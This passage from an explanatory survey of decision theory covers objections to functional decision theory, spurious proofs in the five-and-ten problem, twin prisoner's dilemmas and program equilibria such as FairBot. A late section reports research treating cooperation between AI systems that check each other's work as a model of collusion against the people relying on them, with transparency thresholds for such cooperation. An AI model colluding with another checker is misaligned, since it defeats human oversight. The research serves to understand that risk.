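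This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a *representation theorem* that Joyce proved in 1999. Such a theorem shows that we can describe anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions as maximizing expected utility. It supports a decision theory without relying on intuitions about particular cases. Joyce's theorem covers both causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), because it leaves open how you should work out what would happen if you acted differently. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it covers FDT too.

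Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes your credences stay coherent when you suppose an act, and that you then treat the act as performed. FDT seems to violate both assumptions. In a blackmail case, for example, FDT may recommend refusing to pay because a blackmailer who foresaw your refusal would make no threat. But without a threat, you never refuse. So if you suppose that FDT recommends refusing, you probably don't refuse under that supposition.

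The graph in FDT's formula avoids the incoherence because it has a node for the procedure's output but none for the axioms that determine it. Setting that node to another value still gives probabilities that add up to one. But this works only because whoever drew the graph left out the mathematics that would contradict the supposition, and it doesn't help with the blackmail case. FDT might still be a good rule if Joyce's theorem didn't apply to it, but its defenders would need another argument for maximizing expected utility in this way.

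The third worry is that FDT's suppositions aren't tied to a place or time. If you suppose that you took the car this morning, you can keep the world as it was until then and work out what follows. But a supposition about a function's output applies wherever and whenever anything computes the function. Schwarz says we have no good account of such general suppositions, even when what they suppose is possible. For example, if you suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem, it isn't clear whether its answers to other problems stay the same. If they don't, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

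*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, a blog post by jackmastermind, shows that there are many ways to imagine even one false sum. If 6,288 + 1,048 were not 7,336, addition might have an exception for those two numbers, the plus sign might mean subtraction, or "1,048" might name a different number. The post tentatively suggests excluding every supposition that leads to a contradiction, which would leave only what FDT recommends. But if a procedure took both boxes, the same rule would exclude one-boxing as impossible, so the rule can't show which output is better.

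### What the defenders say

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved claim were false, although that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. FDT also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, such as those about how a forecast would change if the procedure had a different output. People answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

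The comparison with mathematicians is only partly convincing. A mathematician exploring an unproved claim doesn't know whether it is impossible, whereas someone who follows FDT may already know that she will take one box and must still ask what would happen if her procedure took two. The P = NP example is closer to what she needs, but while it suggests that people can reason this way, it doesn't explain how they do it.

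Yudkowsky and Soares want an operation that assumes any given logical statement is true and adjusts all other probabilities to match. They admit they don't know how to define one, so their formula takes a graph as given. Pearl explained how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Soares and Fallenstein are less confident, writing that it isn't clear whether a satisfactory general method exists.

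A method for identifying dependence without causation would have to recognize your decision procedure even if it were disguised or written in another programming language. It would have to handle an opponent who copies you 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. It would also have to determine how a change in your output affects agents who use only an imperfect model of you.

Demski, replying to MacAskill in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, calls the problem grave but thinks that every decision theory faces it. If the universe follows mathematical laws, then supposing that you act differently also means supposing that some mathematical fact is different. Another commenter answers that we can imagine changing the state of a physical system at one moment and then letting its laws run forward. This seems a good answer for causalists, but FDT can't use it because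 a function's output isn't the state of anything at a particular moment.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could perhaps avoid counterpossibles by using logical proof to work out what its options lead to. The *five-and-ten problem*, which *Embedded Agency* explains in detail, shows how this can go wrong. A program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It has its own code and a description of how its surroundings work, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

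One would expect it to find no such proof. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The program will find it and, because $5 is more than $0, will take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
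3. The second half is true too. The program doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this, because it knows its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, P is true" can also prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P. The program finds it and takes the $5.

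The program takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, which is true only because it takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thought won't help, because the logic contains no mistake. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry, gives an informal version: I always choose the larger sum, so if I chose the $5, it would have to be more than $10.

People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this strange thought does no harm because it concerns the worse option. The problem also looks easy from outside because we can imagine putting a different program in place of this one and see what each choice would bring. This requires separating the program from its surroundings, which we have already done but the program has to do from inside.

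### Attempts to repair the program

One repair is to make the program search proofs from shortest to longest and act on the first it finds about each option. It will then take the $10, because the genuine proof that this pays $10 is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this doesn't always work. Suppose the surroundings do a long calculation before paying out the $10. A genuine proof has to include the calculation, but a spurious proof can leave it out, so the spurious proof may be shorter.

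Vladimir Nesov suggested another repair, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the program looks for a proof that it won't take a particular act. If it finds one, it takes that act immediately. Taking the act would make the proved statement false, so no such proof exists if the program's logic proves only true statements. The program then can't prove nonsense about an act by first proving that it won't take it.

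*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) studies programs that have a device for telling whether a statement is provable and test the possible outcomes of each act in a fixed order. The paper proves that such a program is guaranteed to choose the best act only if it starts, for every act, with an outcome at least as good as any possible one. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because any act the program could prove it wouldn't take would look unbeatable.

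The repair requires the program to keep itself from knowing what it will do. Benson-Tilsen adds that the program might delete the rule if it could edit its own code, and that the rule doesn't extend easily to agents that use probabilities.

Searching from the best outcome down also doesn't help to evaluate someone else's choice. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, another program always outputs "Low", and the outputs High, Medium and Low would score 3, 2 and 1. We can prove that it doesn't output Medium, so we can also prove that if it did, it would score 3. A method that checks Medium before High will therefore pick Medium as the best output.

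In *Troll Bridge*, an agent would benefit from crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses because the agent's logic is inconsistent. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross. *Troll Bridge* compares this to refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, because crossing would indicate a fault without causing it.

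Making the program slightly unsure of its situation doesn't help much. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a program that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. The program could instead learn what each act leads to by occasionally trying it at random, as long as it couldn't predict when it would do so. But an act done unpredictably may have different results from the same act done as a rule. An employer who can read a security guard's code might overlook a rare random theft, but wouldn't hire a guard who steals whenever it's profitable. A guard who learned only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable. Random trials therefore give the wrong answer when somebody is predicting the agent, which is when FDT and CDT disagree.

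Other researchers have tried to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two systems in which Löb's theorem doesn't cause this. This removes one route to spurious proofs, but doesn't by itself explain what would happen if a function had a different output. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof lengths might distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a pair of statements that pass this test even though one doesn't intuitively follow from the other.

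### Whether two systems run the same function

MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about which function a physical system computes, a problem that would remain even if we understood counterpossibles. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means the same there as here, but does the same calculation as ours if the sign has the opposite meaning there. He concludes that both whether a predictor has run your procedure and what FDT advises depend on how we choose to interpret the predictor's symbols.

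A defender could answer that the calculators' displays depend on the same sum under either interpretation. You can work out one display from the other, and that may be all FDT needs. But this doesn't answer a more serious version of the objection, which is that we can treat almost any complicated process as computing almost anything if the interpretation is contrived enough. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match FDT's procedure under such an interpretation. A different output would then mean a different economy, but the economy is clearly irrelevant to how many boxes to take.

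Demski agrees that a satisfactory theory must exclude such matches, and that finding one is a major obstacle. But he replies that we need facts about computation anyway, because whether a creature is suffering seems to depend on what its brain computes, not on what it is made of. This gives people who hold that view of the mind a reason to expect a solution, though MacAskill can reject the view.

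### Predictors that rely on signs

In one of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and the predictor knows only your nationality. FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for adopting FDT, because the original argument for one-boxing didn't depend on how the predictor worked.

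A gene you know nothing about would make a better example than nationality, since you know your own nationality. With that change, FDT does seem to recommend two-boxing against the kind of statistical predictor Neal thinks someone could build today.

Demski accepts that FDT might recommend two-boxing in some of these cases and doesn't find this clearly wrong. He also suggests the link may not be purely statistical. For example, perhaps 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that influences how both they and you think about the problem. If your reasoning had led to a different choice, theirs might have too, and this could slightly change what the predictor expects of Scots.

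MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change too suddenly. Suppose a lesion makes people take one box and also directly causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone looks at the lesion, works out that you will take one box, and puts the money in. This person is a predictor, so FDT would presumably recommend taking one box. We can imagine a series of cases between these two, in which the person understands less and less of what they are doing. At some point in the series, a tiny difference in their understanding would change FDT's advice, which MacAskill finds implausible.

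Demski replies that every decision theory has sudden changes like this, because a tiny change in an option's value can make another option better. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. Suppose the forecast matches your procedure's output with probability *d* and is otherwise independent of it. One-boxing is then better by *d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. As *d* falls, this advantage shrinks smoothly and reaches zero when *d* is 0.1%, so the advice changes only when the options are almost equally good. But if a system either represents your procedure or doesn't, the advantage itself jumps, and MacAskill's objection stands. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that your control over similar agents should fall as they become less like you, but doesn't explain how this would work.

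### Doing without counterpossibles

Schwarz suggests supposing something simpler, that you are the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem. This is possible, because such agents could exist. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the similar idea of imagining that you use a different decision function. They object that the predictor modelled your actual function, so you would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently.

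Schwarz could answer that if you had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have examined someone different. This seems to work for Newcomb's problem, but it works less well for a distant twin who came to reason like you independently. She would presumably have been the same even if you had been different, so supposing that you were different gives you no reason to cooperate with her.

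Two other ways out are to rely on correlation alone, and to stay with CDT but allow that you might be a simulation. They give different advice in Newcomb's problem, depending on how the predictor works:

| How the predictor forecasts your choice | FDT | Correlation alone | CDT, if you might be a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By running a conscious simulation of you | take one | take one | take one |
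| By reasoning about your procedure without simulating you | take one | take one | take both |
| From a gene you know nothing about | take both | take one | take both |

On the correlation approach, you ask how well things would go if you *learned* that your procedure gave a certain output. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this evidential version of FDT in a footnote. It requires you to have credences about a procedure's output before you have worked out what that output is. Demski thinks that *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or disproved, goes a long way towards providing them. But if you are already certain of your procedure's output, you face EDT's problem of evaluating an option to which you assign a probability of zero.

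*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* defends the evidential version because real agents are rarely exact copies. If your twin's procedure differs slightly from yours, changing the output of yours may not change the output of hers, so the standard version of FDT recommends defecting. The two outputs are still correlated, so the evidential version recommends cooperating. However, it counts correlations from any source, including a shared gene, so it seems to need something like the tickle defence to let Susan smoke. FDT was designed to avoid needing that defence.

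These correlations also depend on who is reasoning. Two deterministic programs each give only one output for a given input, so there is no rate at which their outputs match. Suppose Alice reads Bob's code, sees that it is much like hers, and is 90% confident that they will make the same choice. With the payoffs from the twin prisoner's dilemma, she should cooperate if she is more than 50.05% confident of this. Someone else might read the same code, think the similarities are superficial, and put the chance of a match at 50%, which favours defecting. Running the programs would show whether their outputs match, but not which estimate was more reasonable beforehand.

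People can agree on how accurate a predictor is if it has a long record, but two strangers who meet once have no such record from which to estimate how correlated their choices are. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, argues that agents can sometimes gather evidence that brings their estimates closer, and that EDT will then recommend giving something up to get it. This helps if the agents agree on what would count as evidence, but more facts about their code may not settle how correlated they are if they disagree about which similarities matter.

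*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts the subjectivity and extends it to counterpossibles. It holds that there is no single correct answer to what would happen if a function gave a different output, just as there is no single correct set of credences, and that we should look only for rules that make such judgements coherent. An agent at the troll's bridge could then expect crossing to go well even after proving that crossing leads to an explosion. But this freedom weakens the case for FDT, because unless the rules of coherence forbid it, a causalist could judge that the boxes would hold the same money whatever her procedure did, and take both without making a mistake.

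The simulation approach replaces counterpossibles with ordinary uncertainty about where you are. A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* quotes a more ambitious version, in which someone facing blackmail might be merely hypothetical, a version of the victim the blackmailer is only considering. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. That seems right, but he could still be a simulation, since a simulation really exists.

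Even so, allowing for the possibility that you are a simulation doesn't always lead to FDT's answer. Suppose you see MacAskill's bomb in the left-hand box, and the predictor's simulation of you saw one too. A comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out that if you care only about yourself, you will reason that your choice makes no difference to you if you are the simulation, and that taking the left-hand box will kill you if you are real. You will therefore pay $100 for the right-hand box, although FDT tells you to take the left. The approach also gives you no reason to cooperate with a distant twin, because your choice has no effect on hers, whichever of the two you are.

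## Cooperation between agents who reason alike or can read each other

Another person's choice can play the same part in a decision as a predictor's forecast. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried the game on colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain it to psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Lewis argued that if the players are enough alike, each faces Newcomb's problem.

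### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In Lewis's version, you and another person sit in separate rooms, each with $1,000 that you can take or leave. If you leave yours, the other person gets $1,000,000, and if she leaves hers, you get $1,000,000. Leaving the money counts as cooperating. The table shows your winnings, with the matching parts of Newcomb's problem in brackets:

| | She leaves her $1,000 (forecast: one box) | She takes her $1,000 (forecast: both boxes) |
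|---|---|---|
| **You leave yours (take one box)** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take yours (take both boxes)** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Every figure is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Her table is yours with the roles exchanged, so the game is two Newcomb problems side by side.

Newcomb's problem and Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether the million depends on a forecast or on another person's choice. Lewis thought this didn't matter, because a predictor can make its forecast by watching a replica of you, and the easiest replica to find is another person who faces the same choice.

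Lewis concluded that favoring one box with a reliable predictor and favoring cooperation with a similar partner are "one opinion in two guises". He rejected that opinion and thought you should defect even if you were certain that your partner would choose as you did. He also argued that Newcomb's problem can't be dismissed as too strange to matter, because prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

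Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that the match is only partial. For example, Newcomb's story leaves out what the predictor wants, and the problem is a two-player dilemma only if she too would prefer you to take one box and to have predicted it.

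José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that Lewis's argument undermines itself. If you are confident that your partner will match your choice, you have in effect ruled out the two outcomes in which your choices differ, so you no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. This seems too strong, because at Lewis's stakes you need to be only 50.05% confident of a match, which leaves all four outcomes open. A reliable predictor also makes two of the outcomes in Newcomb's problem just as unlikely.

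### What each view recommends

Smaller numbers make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose you each get 3 if you both cooperate and 1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Your partner is your psychological twin, and you both know it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends defecting because your twin is in another room and nothing you do will change her choice. If *q* is your credence that she will cooperate, the expected payoff is 3*q* for cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* for defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + *q*, which is positive for any *q*.

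Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends cooperating. If you learned that you were going to cooperate, you would expect her to do the same and give you 3. If you learned that you were going to defect, you would expect 1.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends cooperating, because you and your twin share a procedure whose output settles both choices.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent compares policies, and the best policy for two twins who follow the same one is to cooperate. UDT and EDT recommend different choices when one twin sees what the other chose. Suppose a coin toss decides who goes first, and the second twin sees the first twin's choice before making her own. If the first twin cooperated, the second twin's choice is no longer evidence about the first's, so EDT recommends defecting for 5 instead of cooperating for 3. The first twin can foresee this, so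 she defects too, and both get 1. Under UDT, the twins compare policies as of before the coin toss. Cooperating in both positions gets each twin 3. Cooperating when first and defecting when second gets her 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. An updateless twin therefore cooperates even after seeing that her twin has cooperated.

### How alike the players must be

Real partners are never exact copies. Let *p* be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, whichever choice you make. The evidential values are then:

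- Cooperate: *p* × 3 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 3*p*
- Defect: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 5 = 5 − 4*p*

Cooperating is better if 3*p* is greater than 5 − 4*p*, which means that *p* must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Probability of a match | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Now let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both defect, T the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. The threshold is

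(T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

With Lewis's payoffs, the threshold is $1,001,000 / $2,000,000, or 50.05%. You need much less similarity here because the gain from mutual cooperation is so large compared with the extra $1,000 you get by defecting.

As with a predictor, a match has to be likely given each choice, not just overall. If nine people in ten defect, regardless of whom they are playing, two strangers will make the same choice 82% of the time. But someone who cooperates will meet another cooperator only 10% of the time, so cooperating is worth 0.3 on average and defecting is worth 1.4. If the probability of a match depends on your choice, you should cooperate when three times the probability of a match if you cooperate, plus four times the probability of a match if you defect, is more than 5.

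A causalist objects to using *p* at all, for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. In the calculation, the probability of meeting a cooperator is *p* for a cooperator and 1 − *p* for a defector. But the players are isolated, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so the causalist keeps that probability the same for both choices.

Leslie (1991) replies that this kind of control is good enough. Suppose the other half of the universe contains your exact double, who does whatever you do. If you want a bird to die over there, you only have to throw a stone at the matching bird here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the other death. He agrees that it isn't real causation but thinks it is just as useful for getting things done. The example doesn't answer the causalist, who can say that the double would have thrown his stone anyway, but it shows how odd it would be to hold back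 because you can't influence him, when you know that he will do whatever you do.

In FDT, a match counts only to the extent that it comes from shared reasoning. Suppose shared reasoning makes your partner's choice the same as yours with probability *d*, and she is otherwise equally likely to choose either option. The probability of a match is then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2, which is above 5/7 when *d* is above 3/7.

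### Superrationality

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect.

In columns he wrote in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) called a thinker "superrational" if she takes into account that the other players are reasoning as she is. He argued that in a symmetric game they will all reach the same answer, so she should choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate. Anatol Rapoport had made a similar argument in the 1960s, which J. V. Howard later explained by comparing the players to two good students who do the same sum and get the same result.

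One of Hofstadter's puzzles shows how far this departs from Nash's test. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, who can't contact each other. If exactly one of them sends a telegram, the sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise nobody wins. If they all reason alike, nobody wins if they all decide to send one or all decide not to. The superrational plan is for each to send a telegram with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one does is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%.

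This plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the other nineteen keep to it, you can raise your chance of winning from about 2% to 38% by sending a telegram for certain. A superrational thinker rejects this idea because the others would reason the same way, so everyone would send a telegram and nobody would win.

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, according to LessWrong's entry on the subject. The idea doesn't apply directly when the players are in different positions and have no common answer to reach. Fourny (2017) compares it with several concepts that also drop the assumption that you can change your choice while everyone else's stays fixed. One of these, the perfectly transparent equilibrium, also covers asymmetric games. It is much more doubtful whether ordinary people reason similarly enough for Hofstadter's argument to apply to them.

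### Dependency equilibria

In 2003 Spohn proposed a more general concept, the *dependency equilibrium*, in order to show how cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could be rational. It is a set of probabilities for every combination of the two players' choices. Each choice that a player might make must be at least as good for her as any alternative, when she calculates its value using the other player's probabilities given that choice. If *a* is a choice with a positive probability, *a′* is any alternative and *b* is the other player's choice, then

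Σ P(b | a) × u(a and b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) × u(a′ and b)

The same must hold for the other player.

Suppose both players cooperate with probability 97%, both defect with probability 2%, and each of the two mismatched outcomes has probability 0.5%. Someone who cooperates almost always meets a cooperator, so cooperating is worth about 2.98. Someone who defects meets a defector 80% of the time, so defecting is worth 1.8. If we shrink the three smaller probabilities towards zero in proportion, the values approach 3 and 1.8. Spohn uses such a limit to define what a player should expect from a choice that has zero probability, where the ordinary formula would divide by zero. Mutual cooperation with probability 1 therefore counts as a dependency equilibrium.

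In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are independent of each other. Game theorists also use correlated equilibria, in which both players respond to a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. But a player who considers ignoring the signal still assumes that the other will follow it, so the signal doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does. In a dependency equilibrium, the probabilities a player assigns to the other's actions change with the player's own choice.

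Spohn explains the link between the players' choices by including their reasoning in the causal model, as he does in his case for taking one box. He doesn't think that one choice influences the other. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, for example if the players' choices are independent, so the concept allows for cooperation without showing that two particular players should expect it of each other.

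### Programs that read each other's code

Each twin can only infer what the other will do, but a computer program might be able to check. In the 1980s, Howard and the economist R. Preston McAfee each described a prisoner's dilemma in which the players are programs that receive each other's source code before they choose. Moshe Tennenholtz generalized the idea in 2004. In his version, two people each submit a program, and the programs play the game. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs that forms a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person could gain by submitting a different program while the other person's stays the same.

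All three discussed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 3 each. If you replaced your CliqueBot with any other program, the other CliqueBot would defect and you would get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

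This kind of cooperation is fragile. Adding a comment to one program, or rewriting it in another language, makes both programs defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a fix in which each program has a small chance of acting without running a simulation. If that chance is 1%, the chain of simulations ends after 100 levels on average.

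Barasz and colleagues study *FairBot*, a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it might seem that neither would find a proof and both would defect. Slepnev's proof uses Löb's theorem, which also explains why a program took the smaller sum in the five-and-ten problem.

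Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, B the statement that the second cooperates with the first, and M the statement that both are true.

1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes B true. In the same way, a proof of B makes A true.
2. If there is a proof of M, there are also proofs of A and B separately. By step 1, A and B are then both true, so M is true.
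3. So if M is provable, M is true. The system can prove this, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove M.
5. Each FairBot finds its proof and cooperates.

The fourth step relies on Löb's theorem. To prove the theorem, logicians construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then M is true".

1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and by putting these together it can prove M.
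2. We already know that if M is provable, it is true. So if L is provable, M is true.
3. That is exactly what L states, so we have just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, M is true.

This argument doesn't assume that either program will cooperate, so neither has to cooperate first. Two FairBots also cooperate when their code differs, even if they use different programming languages and, in many cases, different systems of logic.

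FairBot cooperates even with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, which Barasz and colleagues consider a mistake. They compare it to infecting your friends with a cold to repay the virus for not making you sicker. Their *PrudentBot* cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second proof needs a slightly stronger logic. FairBot, for example, defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. To prove that FairBot will find none, PrudentBot has to assume that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself.

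| | Exact copy | The same program, rewritten | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| **FairBot** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| **PrudentBot** | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |

No program can do best against every opponent, because someone could always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. In games with several good outcomes, two programs that can both prove they will reach some agreement still need a way to choose which agreement, and FairBot's rule doesn't provide one.

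Barasz and colleagues don't claim that their result means intelligent agents will cooperate in real dilemmas. Their programs get perfectly reliable copies of each other's code and may need impossibly long computations.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so no real computer could run it. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if it finds none. Two copies of this version cooperate if *k* is large enough, though it seems even clearer than with FairBot that they should use up their search and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument.

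The two copies cooperate as long as *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved for proofs of limited length. Roughly, suppose a system can prove, for every *k*, that a statement about *k* is true if it has a proof within a certain length. Then the statement is true for every *k* above some threshold. The length limit has to grow fast enough with *k* to leave room for the proof. It easily does here, because the proof mentions *k* but doesn't have to repeat the search, and writing *k* takes only about as many symbols as it has digits.

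The theorem covers more than exact copies. Two different programs with different search limits will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each searches far enough, with an allowance for the length of the other's code.

Critch showed that a threshold exists but didn't calculate it. Levine lists calculating it as an open problem, since the result is useful in practice only if the required search is short enough to carry out.

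### The 2026 formalization

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) puts the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It specifies exactly which logic the programs use and how to measure the length of a proof. Critch had expected that the effort a system needs to check its own proofs would be roughly proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit for their system and showed that it is enough for the FairBots to cooperate. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean, and the computer checked every theorem.

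They also solved an open problem about FairBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

The open problem was what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit on proof length. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot. The same exchange turns any proof about the programs into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and is exploited.

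Some other match-ups remain unsolved because one program has to prove that another program's search will fail, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough.

### Transparency and collusion

Duclaux and colleagues were interested in AI systems that people set up to check each other's work. The checking fails if two such systems cooperate against the people who rely on them. The researchers therefore treated mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion, and asked how much the programs must know about each other to cooperate.

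When players chose among eight programs that could read each other perfectly, mutual defection was still an equilibrium. There were also equilibria in which both players always cooperated, and in all of these both players used the limited FairBot at least one time in nine. In simulations where the more successful programs became more common, every population that started from a random mixture ended up cooperating fully. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

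Next, they gave each program only partial information, as probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. When the programs had to be 80% confident, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, there was an equilibrium with full cooperation, and every simulated population reached it. When the programs needed to be only 50% confident, 14% transparency was enough, or 7% with another way of generating the information. When they had to be certain, only full transparency was enough.

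The exact figures are weak evidence about real AI systems, because they depend on which eight programs the researchers chose and on an assumption about the unsolved match-ups. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency but no longer at a single threshold. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that modern AI systems can't usefully read each other's millions of parameters. Their method instead uses language models to write and interpret readable code for these systems.

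### Parametric games

A program that searches for proofs either finds one or doesn't. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, published in June, studied agents that respond to each other by degrees and improve through small adjustments, as most machine-learning systems do. Each player *i* sets a number θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player responds to the other's number. If γ is 0, neither responds to the other at all.

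If you raise your number slightly, you cooperate more often, which costs you something. But if γ is positive, the other player also cooperates more often, which benefits you. Todorov and colleagues proved that when both players start near 50%, selfish adjustments lead towards cooperation if γ is above

(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

and towards defection if it is below. With payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0, the threshold is 3/7. This is the same number as the degree of shared reasoning that twins need if they are otherwise equally likely to choose either option. In both cases, a change in your own cooperation has to bring with it at least 3/7 as large a change in the other player's.

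The formula covers only the direction of the first adjustments. Players may move towards cooperation at first but end up where one of them would gain by defecting, so Todorov and colleagues tested separately whether the end point is an equilibrium. They also let the players learn the coupling. Players who began with enough coupling learned to cooperate, but those who began with none didn't reliably discover it. Cooperation of this kind may therefore depend on someone building in the coupling from the start.

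### Where causation comes in

These results show that conditional cooperation can be stable in a one-shot dilemma, without any promise or threat of punishment, when agents can inspect each other. They don't show that it is rational to take one box once the contents of the boxes are fixed, because the programs read each other's code, and reading is a causal process. If your opponent has submitted FairBot, submitting a program that always defects causes FairBot to defect, and you get 1. Submitting FairBot yourself causes your opponent's program to cooperate, and you get 3. A causalist would therefore submit FairBot, just as she would turn herself into a one-boxer before the predictor examined her.

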